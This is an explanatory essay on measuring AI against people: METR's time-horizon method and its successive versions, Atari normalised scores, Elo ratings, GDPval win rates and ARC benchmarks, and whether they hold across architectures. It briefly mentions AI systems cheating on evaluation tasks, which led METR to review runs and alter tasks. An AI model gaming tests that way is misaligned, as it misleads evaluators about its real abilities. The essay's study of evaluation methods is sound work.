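# Measuring AI on a human scale: would task-duration and human-baseline metrics survive a change of architecture?

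## What a human scale for AI is, and why it might outlast language models

A human scale for artificial intelligence (AI) measures what a machine can do by how long a person would need for the tasks it completes, or by how it compares with people on the same test. The best-known example is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. Evaluators have tried such scales mostly on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text. But the scales are not defined in terms of language models. The time a programmer needs for a task does not depend on what kind of machine is tested on it, so the scales might work for AI of any design, including designs nobody has built yet.

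Researchers want a human unit because they usually test AI on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield percentage scores with no meaning outside the benchmark. Nearly the same score can represent a specialist's knowledge on one benchmark and routine computer use on another. Experts in the field average about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, according to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. People complete 72% of the tasks on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary desktop software, according to figures from the benchmark's makers cited in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

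Each benchmark also distinguishes between models only within a limited range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, although the second was much better. To address this, they fitted 38 benchmarks onto one numerical scale. GPT-5 came out at about 2.6, but they concede that it is still unclear what 2.6 means. They offer two ways to interpret the scores. One uses "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps" as a unit, which helps only people who remember both models well. The other converts the scores into human working time.

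People are the obvious reference because, according to *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they are the only existing example of general intelligence. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, now asks developers for a human baseline or, if they have none, another way to interpret the score. But in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, 146 papers gave a human baseline and 305 did not.

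### Human time and human baselines

The human time of a task is how long people with the relevant skill take to complete it, as measured or estimated. In METR's collection, picking out the one script among four file names takes a person 3 seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. A system's time horizon is the human time of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR reads it off a curve fitted to the system's successes and failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure, puts the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. This measures how hard the tasks are, not how long o3 works on them. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete,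 according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

In the other family of measures, evaluators give people and machines the same test and use the people's performance as the human baseline. They report the machine's rank, its win rate, or a human-normalised score, on which random play is 0% and the human baseline is 100%. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and calculating what share of them a system outperforms in each of ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition.

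### Judging a system by its results

An architecture is the design of an AI system: what it computes, how it learns and how it acts. A paradigm is a family of architectures and training methods that dominates for a time, such as today's large language models. Neither kind of human scale takes architecture or paradigm into account, because both use black-box testing, which means judging a system only by its results. METR gives a system a task, and a program scores the output. Burnell and colleagues deliberately list faculties in terms of what a system accomplishes, without specifying how, to avoid assuming any particular way of building one.

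A black-box test can in principle measure any system that accepts a task and returns a result. David Rein, who co-wrote the METR paper, argued in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP, recorded in September 2025, that the same unit can be applied to the simple language tests of the 2010s, whose questions take people a few seconds. METR has also measured Tesla's self-driving software on the time scale and found that it improved by about 0.6 doublings a year. But METR had to use an entirely different method of calculation, and nearly every other system it has measured is a language model.

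A single result doesn't show a system's capability profile, the pattern of its strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task. Rein illustrates this with the job of human computer in the 1940s, shortly before electronic calculators. Someone judging by the human labour involved would have rated multiplying ten-digit numbers as extremely hard and expected machines to take a very long time to master it. Machines mastered it within a few years, while remaining useless at nearly everything else an office clerk did.

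### Why a change of architecture matters

People who prepare tests for dangerous AI have to do so before they know what the dangerous system will look like. Kwa and colleagues note that many leading developers have committed to basing safety measures on the capabilities they measure, and such commitments may remain in force after the models their drafters had in mind are replaced. Rein offered a rough marker: METR would be a lot more concerned at a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, because it would then be plausible to hand weeks of research work to AI systems and so speed up AI development itself. He added that he had become less sure of such markers. If a company or government did write 40 hours into a rule, the rule would protect people only if a 40-hour horizon meant the same thing for the next kind of system as it did for the previous one.

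A new paradigm could disrupt the measurements in two ways that are easy to confuse. First, it could change the rate of progress. METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Rein names new paradigms among the things that might change this. Forecasts would then fail, but the scale would still be sound, and METR would record faster or slower growth. Second, it could change what a reading means, so that a 40-hour system of the new kind can do much more, or much less, than a 40-hour language model. This would be harder to notice, because the graph might look ordinary. A scale is paradigm-independent if the same reading means the same thing for systems of different paradigms.

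### Why METR chose task length

Rein says METR's researchers measured tasks by human time because they wanted a single quantity to plot over many years. Until then, anyone comparing AI in 2017 with AI in 2025 had to judge by feel how much harder the new benchmarks were than the old ones. Human time runs continuously from seconds to hours, so it covers both. The researchers don't give independence from architecture as a main reason for their choice.

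METR also wanted a number that people could connect with real work, so it times professionals who might plausibly do such tasks for a living rather than randomly chosen people. METR's announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, argues that this connection gives a measurement absolute meaning, whereas most benchmarks show only that one model is better than another.

Language models could answer questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad and still have trouble booking a flight. Most benchmarks become harder by asking for rarer knowledge, which is where language models are strong. METR thought they struggled more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with any single step. Timing people who already have the expertise excludes their years of study, so the result is closer to the number of actions a task requires. Rein would have liked to count the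 actions directly, but METR found that hard to do.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, objected that someone who can solve a simple differential equation may take about as long to do it as most people take to multiply two two-digit numbers by hand, yet the equation is surely harder in some sense. Rein granted the point and said that leaving out expertise was intentional, though he called this speculative territory.

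METR looked at some other measures of difficulty, though Rein says it certainly didn't look at all of them. The share of people who succeed at a task depends heavily on who tries it, and people can fail because they are bored or don't know a tool as easily as because the task is hard. Ratings of how "messy" a task is vary with the rater, and one of Rein's colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks messy. The market price of the work mixes time with expertise, and Rein distrusts expertise as a guide to what is hard for machines because of the story of the human computers. Human time also tracked how often models succeeded. In March 2025, the best models almost always succeeded on tasks that took people under 4 minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about 4 hours.

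This doesn't mean the scale holds for every kind of AI. Kwa and colleagues caution that a time horizon always depends on the domain, the set of tasks, and the skill and background knowledge of the people timed.

### The case for independence in six premises

No single work appears to set out the whole argument that human scales are independent of architecture, so this section reconstructs it from claims and working assumptions across the literature. The reconstruction uses human time as its example. Replacing "human time" with "human scores" gives the version for human baselines.

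1. Human time is a property of the task. People do the timing, and the result stays the same whichever AI system later attempts the task. For its shortest tasks METR even finished the writing before seeing any AI attempts, as Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper's first version. Romero and colleagues make a related case for human references in general: a scale built from a population of AI models has a very volatile reference point, because the models change so fast.

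2. Human time orders difficulty for any system. If people need longer for one group of tasks than for another, machines will fail at it more often. METR treats this as a condition of using its measure at all: human time "must strongly predict" difficulty for AI. Romero and colleagues anticipate the reply that a common scale for people and machines is wishful thinking. They answer that the errors of the two are correlated, provided one finds a good stand-in for difficulty. Independence asks for more than a correlation in today's models, since the ordering has to hold for architectures that nobody has tested.

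3. Equal steps on the scale are equal gains. METR counts progress in doublings, so that a move from one hour to two counts for as much as a move from one minute to two. Behind this lies a conversion curve, a function that links the human time of tasks to their difficulty for machines. METR's model takes the curve to be a straight line once human time is on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out to relax. For the scale to survive a new paradigm, the curve must keep its shape as well.

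4. One number describes a system well enough. Two systems with a two-hour horizon need not succeed at exactly the same tasks, but their differences must be too small to matter for the purpose at hand. Ho and colleagues make the corresponding assumption for their own scale, say outright that it is not strictly true, and keep it for the sake of simplicity. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a profile.

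5. The test conditions favour no kind of system. METR generally gives people and AI agents the same instructions and the same means of acting, and it sets the agents a limit on time and on the amount of text they may process. Fairness between people and language models is only part of what the argument needs. The conditions must also be fair between a language model and, say, a system that starts badly and improves with weeks of practice.

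6. The same reading has the same practical consequences. Kwa and colleagues single out a horizon of one month, about 167 working hours, partly because new employees begin to earn their keep after roughly that long. They cannot rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, even half the time, would transform society. The premise is that a one-month reading from an unfamiliar architecture would justify the same expectation.

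The assumptions people rely on depend on how they use the scale. A forecaster who extends a line of doublings needs the steps to be equal, but someone who only wants to rank systems does not. Someone writing a safety rule may not need equal steps either, but depends entirely on the practical consequences being the same, because the rule exists to prevent them.

The assumptions are disputed even for language models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that work on long tasks, describes two questions as contested: what counts as the same task for models of different eras, and whether human time on a benchmark carries over to messier work. In a discussion of the essay *the length of horizons* on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected that AI minds have a quite different shape from human ones, so a good proxy for human ability will not carry over to them. The reply was that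 AI minds may well need different measures, but that nobody yet has much idea what the differences are, and people remain the main source of evidence about how any agent behaves.

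## How the task-completion time horizon is calculated

METR calculates a time horizon in five steps. It chooses tasks, times people on them, runs an AI system several times on each task, fits a success curve to the results, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. The success curve gives the system's probability of completing a task based on how long the task takes people. Only the last three steps involve the AI system.

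### Choosing tasks and timing people

METR's tasks come from three collections. HCAST contains software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems, and SWAA contains short tasks that METR wrote for this measurement. Every task must be self-contained, well specified and scorable by a program.

Each task should also be one coherent piece of work. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could take one each and finish within the hour. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

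METR then pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the ordinary average calculated on a logarithmic scale. This reduces the influence of one very slow person. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. For some tasks METR has no reliable times of this kind, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody needed while checking the task for faults. This affects the longest tasks most.

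### Running the AI system

A language model on its own only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and manages its use of them. The evaluators use a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold that suits the model and to fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then start six independent runs on every task in a larger test set, about a thousand runs in all. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the word fragments a model processes.

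The runs take about a day in theory, but METR needs at least one to two weeks because the software breaks, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs for cheating and rescore them. The evaluators also check whether the token limit was generous enough. Much of this step depends on the system being a language model. Someone testing a system that does not work in tokens would have to invent an equivalent limit.

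### Fitting the success curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a record of the system's successes and failures. It fits a logistic curve to them, an S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for yes-or-no outcomes. The formula is:

log-odds of success = a − b·log2(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and log2(t) is the number of doublings from one minute to t. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A 50% chance of success means odds of 1 and log-odds of 0, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 and log-odds of about 1.39.

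For each system, the fitting program finds the values of a and b that best match the system's record. The value of a is the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. The log-odds reach zero at 2^(a/b) minutes, which is the 50% horizon.

Suppose that b is 0.7 and the 50% horizon is 120 minutes. To find the 80% horizon, one has to work out how much shorter a task must be for the log-odds to rise from 0 to 1.39. Each halving of the human time adds 0.7, so it takes 1.39 ÷ 0.7, or about two halvings. The 80% horizon is therefore about 30 minutes. With this slope, every doubling of human time cuts the odds almost exactly in half, which makes the rest of the curve easy to calculate:

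| Human time of the task | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 8 | 11% |

The ratio between the two horizons depends only on b. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) reported on LessWrong in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio is about 5.5, which implies a b of a little under 0.6, so GPT-5's success rate fell somewhat more gradually with task length than in the example. According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, as we would expect if b stays about the same from model to model.

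By using this formula, METR assumes that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. This is only roughly true of the language models METR has tested, since Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time.

For an unfamiliar kind of system the assumption could fail much worse, and the horizon alone would not show it. The fitting program returns an a and a b for almost any record of successes and failures, even if human time has almost no relation to how hard the tasks are for the system. Another system with a 50% horizon of two hours might have a b of only 0.1. It would succeed at 57% of 15-minute tasks and 43% of 16-hour tasks, and by the formula its 80% horizon would be half a second. The two-hour figure would be correct but almost useless. Anyone applying the method to a new architecture would need to look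 at the slope and at the individual tasks around the curve before comparing its horizon with a language model's. METR publishes both the curve and the tasks for the models it measures.

### Two common misreadings

People often misread METR's chart because the measure behind it is complicated, according to MIT Technology Review's coverage, as summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, but some readers think it means the system can work on its own for two hours. AI agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go where a person would use trial and error, and they have less to look up. METR does not publish how long the agents take because this varies greatly with the company hosting the model and with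 the setup.

The other mistake is to assume that the system always succeeds on tasks shorter than its horizon. The system in the table above fails a third of one-hour tasks and a fifth of half-hour tasks. The 50% success rate at two hours is also an average, and the chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again would not have changed the outcome for most of them.

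The 99% horizon would be more useful to someone who needs a dependable system. In the worked example, it would be 76 seconds. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar but has not measured it.

### From horizons to a doubling time

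METR plots each model's horizon against its release date and fits a trend to the models that were the most capable at release. The horizon axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. In the March 2025 paper the researchers also tried growth by a constant amount per year and hyperbolic growth, which speeds up until it becomes infinite at a definite date. Exponential growth fitted much better than either. METR also rejects a trend that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different predictions of where growth will stop.

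That first set of measurements, now called Time Horizon 1.0, used 170 tasks. The horizon doubled every 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223 days. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, had a horizon of just under an hour.

In January 2026 METR replaced these measurements with a new version, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a system could easily cheat. It gave 26 of the altered tasks a new human time. It also moved the tests from its own software to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute, though this had only a small effect on the results.

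| | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more that METR timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures for the period since 2019 agree so well partly because they share data. METR reused the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because running them on the new tasks would have required significant changes to the scaffold. Today's models descend directly from these three. If evaluators have to make significant changes to the test setup to cover seven years of one paradigm, they will probably have to do so for a different one.

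For the later periods, progress looks faster on the new tasks. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.7 doublings longer than the first GPT-4's on the old tasks and 6.5 doublings longer on the new ones. The time between the two models' releases is the same in both cases, so each doubling must have taken less time on the new tasks. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

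Most of the new horizons lie within the old confidence intervals, so the new estimates do not discredit the earlier results. But the models and most of the tasks were the same. If changing some of the tasks can cut one language model's horizon by half and raise another's by half, the choice of tasks could matter at least as much when comparing a language model with a system built on other principles.

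### The ceiling of the task suite

To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR gives each horizon a confidence interval to show how far it might move with a different selection of tasks and runs. To calculate the interval, METR draws random samples from its groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs, and refits the curve to each sample. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks, with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

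With its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, the interval became too wide for the horizon to be very informative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time of more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, small differences in the sample could move the upper end of the curve by days. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, but she considered the 14 completed tasks strong evidence of progress.

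In April 2026 the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's time-horizon chart, which he called the most famous chart in AI, might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

The task collection sets the ceiling, and METR can raise it by adding longer tasks. Until then, two systems above the ceiling can get similar results even if one can do much longer tasks than the other. If a new architecture capable of month-long tasks had arrived in the summer of 2026, METR's tests would have shown that its time horizon exceeded 16 hours, but not by how much.

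### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published its next version on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The new suite, TH2, includes tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original. It also has more open-ended work that requires judgment, and the models did worse at it. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to the technology news site The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

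The new doubling time is about half the original paper's seven months, but it doesn't show that progress sped up in 2026. The seven-month figure covers the years from 2019, and the rate was already higher in the later part of that period. Even on the original 170 tasks, horizons had doubled every 109 days (3.6 months) since 2024. Faisal and Newsroom America both wrongly say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the figure Time Horizon 1.1 gave for the years since 2023.

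A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Ten times Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes is about 53 hours, so a horizon of about 40 hours, or a work week, in late 2026 fits the faster trend. The step from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours took about 15 months, but would have taken at least two years at the slower rate. If the faster rate continued, the horizon would reach a work month of 167 hours in another seven or eight months.

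Forty hours is also the time horizon that Rein named in September 2025 as a marker for greater concern. But the new measurement uses different tasks from the ones used then, and METR obtained the human times in a different way.

### How METR gets human times for very long tasks

METR can pay several people to do most of its shorter tasks and record how long they take. Each attempt at a 40-hour task would occupy a skilled professional for a week, and METR's usual method discards the attempt if that person fails. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Faisal reports that the human times in TH2 are also mostly estimates.

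Saying that a model can do a week's work therefore means something slightly different from saying that GPT-4 could do a few minutes' work. METR timed people on most of the short tasks, but the week is largely an estimate of how long a person would need. An error in that estimate would affect a language model and any other kind of system equally if they attempted the same tasks, so it would not favour one architecture, but it would weaken the connection with human working time. The doubling time is less sensitive to such errors. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though individual horizons changed much more.

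How precisely a task is specified also matters more as tasks get longer. By March 2026, AI agents had written a C compiler and ported a large computer game to a different system, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that agents seemed to have a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks like these, when the best measurement on METR's suite was about 12 hours. She expected the horizon on METR's kind of task to pass a hundred hours too by the end of 2026, if anyone could still measure it. The November measurement of about a week is below that but well above the 24 hours she had forecast in January.

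### Whether a month-long task is one task

Cotra also wonders whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense once tasks take several weeks. Finding the fault behind one failed test takes about an hour, and the work can hardly be shared because each step depends on what the person has just learned. Writing a simple browser game takes about a day. Several people could divide it up, but the parts affect one another so much that one person alone would probably be fastest. A team, however, can split a month-long project into parts, write down how they fit together, and finish sooner than any one member could.

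Many projects that take several months may therefore be collections of shorter tasks, much as a school test with a hundred sums is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. METR's rule about the thousand mathematics problems excludes such collections when they are trivial to divide. For large software projects, it is much harder to tell whether dividing the work is trivial or a substantial part of the job.

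If nearly all long projects could be divided this way, then agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage and divide the work, and others would do it. An 80-hour horizon would then be as useful as a one-year horizon, and further doublings would matter very little. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a large project benefit from an intuitive grasp of the whole that no written plan fully captures, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed that grasp might take two months. But AI agents are cheaper and far more patient than people, and could keep much more thorough records than any human team would.

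One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring such work instead by the calendar time a large team would need. The hundred sums would count as thirty seconds, because a hundred people could do one each. A mathematical conjecture that one person has to think about for a year would still count as about a year if extra people couldn't speed it up.

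## Scores, ranks and win rates measured against people

Evaluators can compare a machine with people without timing anyone, by giving both the same game or assignment and comparing the points, wins, quality of the work or number of moves. This avoids the question of whether a month-long project is one task. Researchers have applied such comparisons to very different machines, including chess engines that search millions of positions, networks that learned video games by trial and error, and language models. But whether a machine counts as "human level" depends heavily on which people it is compared with and how the evaluators combine the results.

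### Human-normalised scores on Atari games

In the 2010s, researchers tested many learning programs on a set of 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Averaging the raw scores would have been meaningless, because some games award points one at a time and others by the thousand. So the researchers converted each score into a percentage:

human-normalised score = (AI − random) ÷ (human − random)

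The three terms are the points that the AI system, a human tester and random button-pressing earn in the same game. If random play earns 100 points, the tester 1,100 and the system 2,100, the system's score is (2,100 − 100) ÷ (1,100 − 100), or 200%. DQN, a neural network published in 2015, was the first program to reach human level by this measure in a large number of the games, according to *GDI* (2021), a paper on learning algorithms.

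The formula gives every point in a game the same value and uses the tester's score to represent people in general. It is also unstable when the tester barely beats random play, because the small denominator turns a modest result into a very large percentage.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) describes the standard tester's scores as those of a beginner and compares them with the human world records, which exist for 58 of the 61 games it covers. On the usual scale, the record holders had a median score of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Rainbow, a leading program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. A score of 200% is twice the tester's, but in a game where the record is 4,400%, it is only 4.5% of the way from random play to the record.

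The choice between mean and median can also determine whether a program appears better or worse than a person. Imagine a program that scores 5,000% in one game and 50% in four others. Its mean is 1,040% and its median is 50%, so a researcher could call it ten times as good as a person or half as good. A few games also pull up the mean of the world records, which is more than twenty times their median.

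In 2020 the developers of a program called Agent57 claimed superhuman performance because it beat the baseline in each of the 57 games, not just on average. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) still rejects the claim because the baseline was so weak, and supplies human world records for all 57 games as a replacement. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) proposes counting the games in which a program at least equals the record. One extreme score can't distort this count, but a program that narrowly misses a record gets no more credit than one that plays at random. World records also don't represent typical human performance, since a record holder may have practised a single game for years.

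The choice of tester affects whether a machine counts as "superhuman", and it can also change which of two machines has the higher mean score across several games. Within a single game, a better tester shrinks every machine's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. But the factor differs from game to game. Suppose that program A scores 400% and 100% in two games and program B scores 100% and 300%. A has the higher mean, 250% against 200%. If the record then replaces the old baseline, and is ten times as high in the first game and twice as high in the second, measured from random play, A's scores become 40% and 50% and B's become 10% and 150%. B now leads by 80% to 45%. Programs of different architectures are likely to have different strengths, so comparisons between them are especially prone to this reversal.

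### Elo ratings in chess and Go

Chess players compare their strength with Elo ratings, which predict the result of a game from the difference between two numbers:

A's expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A player who is 200 points ahead has an expected score of 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead has 91%, or odds of ten to one. After each game, players gain points if they did better than the formula predicted and lose points if they did worse. The formula is the same for people, search programs and neural networks.

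Elo ratings have no natural zero. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone with half the rating of Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, is not half as good at chess. But ratings can be converted into strengths, where twice the strength means twice the odds of beating any given opponent. Each doubling corresponds to about 120 Elo points. A given gain in Elo therefore always multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, whereas a given gain in Atari percentage has no such fixed meaning.

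Elo ratings are not securely tied to human performance. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave its predictions unchanged. A rating can be compared with human skill only if people are in the same pool of players or a chain of games connects them to it. The best chess engines no longer lose to people. The formula predicts that an engine rated 1,200 points above a grandmaster will score 99.9% against them, and that one rated 1,600 points above will score 99.99%, so it would take thousands of games against the grandmaster to tell the two engines apart. Engine testers get far more information by having engines play each other.

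The measured gap between engines and people then depends on old games. If an early estimate of that gap was 100 points too large, every later engine's rating contains the same error, and games between engines cannot reveal it. DeepMind had a related problem rating its Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Ratings calculated only from games between versions of the program came out unrealistically high, so the researchers added the matches that earlier versions had played against the professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

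Comparing players through a chain of games also works only if the gaps between them add up. If A beats B at odds of ten to one, and B beats C at ten to one, then A should beat C at a hundred to one. This may not hold between players of very different kinds. Strong Go programs, for example, have lost to a strategy that amateurs can beat.

Draws are another problem at the top of the scale. Chess engines make so few clear mistakes that, from the normal starting position, a better engine would draw with a weaker one almost endlessly. Tournament organisers therefore start games from positions that already favour one side. The Forum essay questions whether these tournaments still measure chess ability, because neither engine would have reached such a position by itself. The measured gap between two engines now depends partly on which positions the organisers pick.

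Even so, Elo suits games well, because being good at a game is nearly the same as winning it, but most work has no opponent. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about a thousand to one. The winner isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming, because it may write only slightly better programs every time.

### Blind comparison with professionals' work

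OpenAI turned office work into a contest of this kind with its benchmark GDPval. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the gross domestic product of the United States. They built the tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and published 220 of them. The assignments include legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts. Expert graders see a model's work beside a person's without knowing which is which, and rate one as better than, as good as or worse than the other, as Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* explains. The usual summary is:

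win-or-tie rate = (comparisons won + comparisons tied) ÷ all comparisons

The best model at the launch in September 2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Parity on this measure is above 50%, because ties count in favour of the model, so 47.6% is further from parity than it appears. Suppose that graders prefer the model's work 30 times in 100, prefer the professional's 52 times and see no difference 18 times. The model's win-or-tie rate is then 48% and the professional's is 70%. Two equally good workers with the same share of ties would each reach 59%.

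A win rate is also reliable only if graders recognise better work, and it doesn't measure how much better the work is. Models can also win for different reasons. Claude did especially well on visual quality, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and calculation and lost more often over formatting. If an architecture produced plain documents with flawless calculations, its win rate would depend on how much the graders cared about appearance.

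By December 2025, OpenAI reported a win-or-tie rate of 70.9% on GDPval for GPT-5.2, well above any plausible threshold for parity. The benchmark has since become less prominent. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval score when it announced GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GDPval-AA among the additional evaluations, outside the company's main index.

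Beating a professional's work is also a different standard from being good enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A win rate doesn't measure this shortfall, because a model can win a comparison in which both pieces of work are poor.

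### Chollet's case for measuring learning

Points, ratings and win rates measure how well a system performs, regardless of how it came to perform that well. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet objected that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. A chess engine's rating is therefore a poor guide to how well it would play an unfamiliar game. Chollet proposed instead measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. By this measure, two equally skilled systems can score very differently if one needed a million practice games and the other needed ten.

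To measure this, a test has to control both practice and prior knowledge. Practice is simple to control in principle, since the test can use tasks that nobody has seen. Prior knowledge is harder, because any learner has to assume something about the world to generalise from a few examples, and assumptions that help with some tasks hurt with others. Chollet concluded that there is no neutral starting point, so a test should state which assumptions it relies on. He chose assumptions that people seem to have from very early in life. These allow a fair comparison with people, who are still the only known example of general intelligence.

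Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation built this idea into a series of benchmarks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the permitted assumptions: objects persist and can collide, shapes have symmetries and insides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Its designers leave out language, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

The choice makes architectures harder to compare. A system with no built-in notion of an object would have to acquire one during the test, and could score low even if it learned very quickly. Chollet's measure is meant to be relative to people in this respect. An unfamiliar machine's low score could reflect slow learning or just a different starting point, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

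Controlling for practice has also proved difficult. The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks used coloured grids in which the test-taker had to infer a rule from a few examples. A puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, it sent the grids as numbers without mentioning the benchmark or which colour each number stood for, but the model still used the correct colours in its reasoning. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

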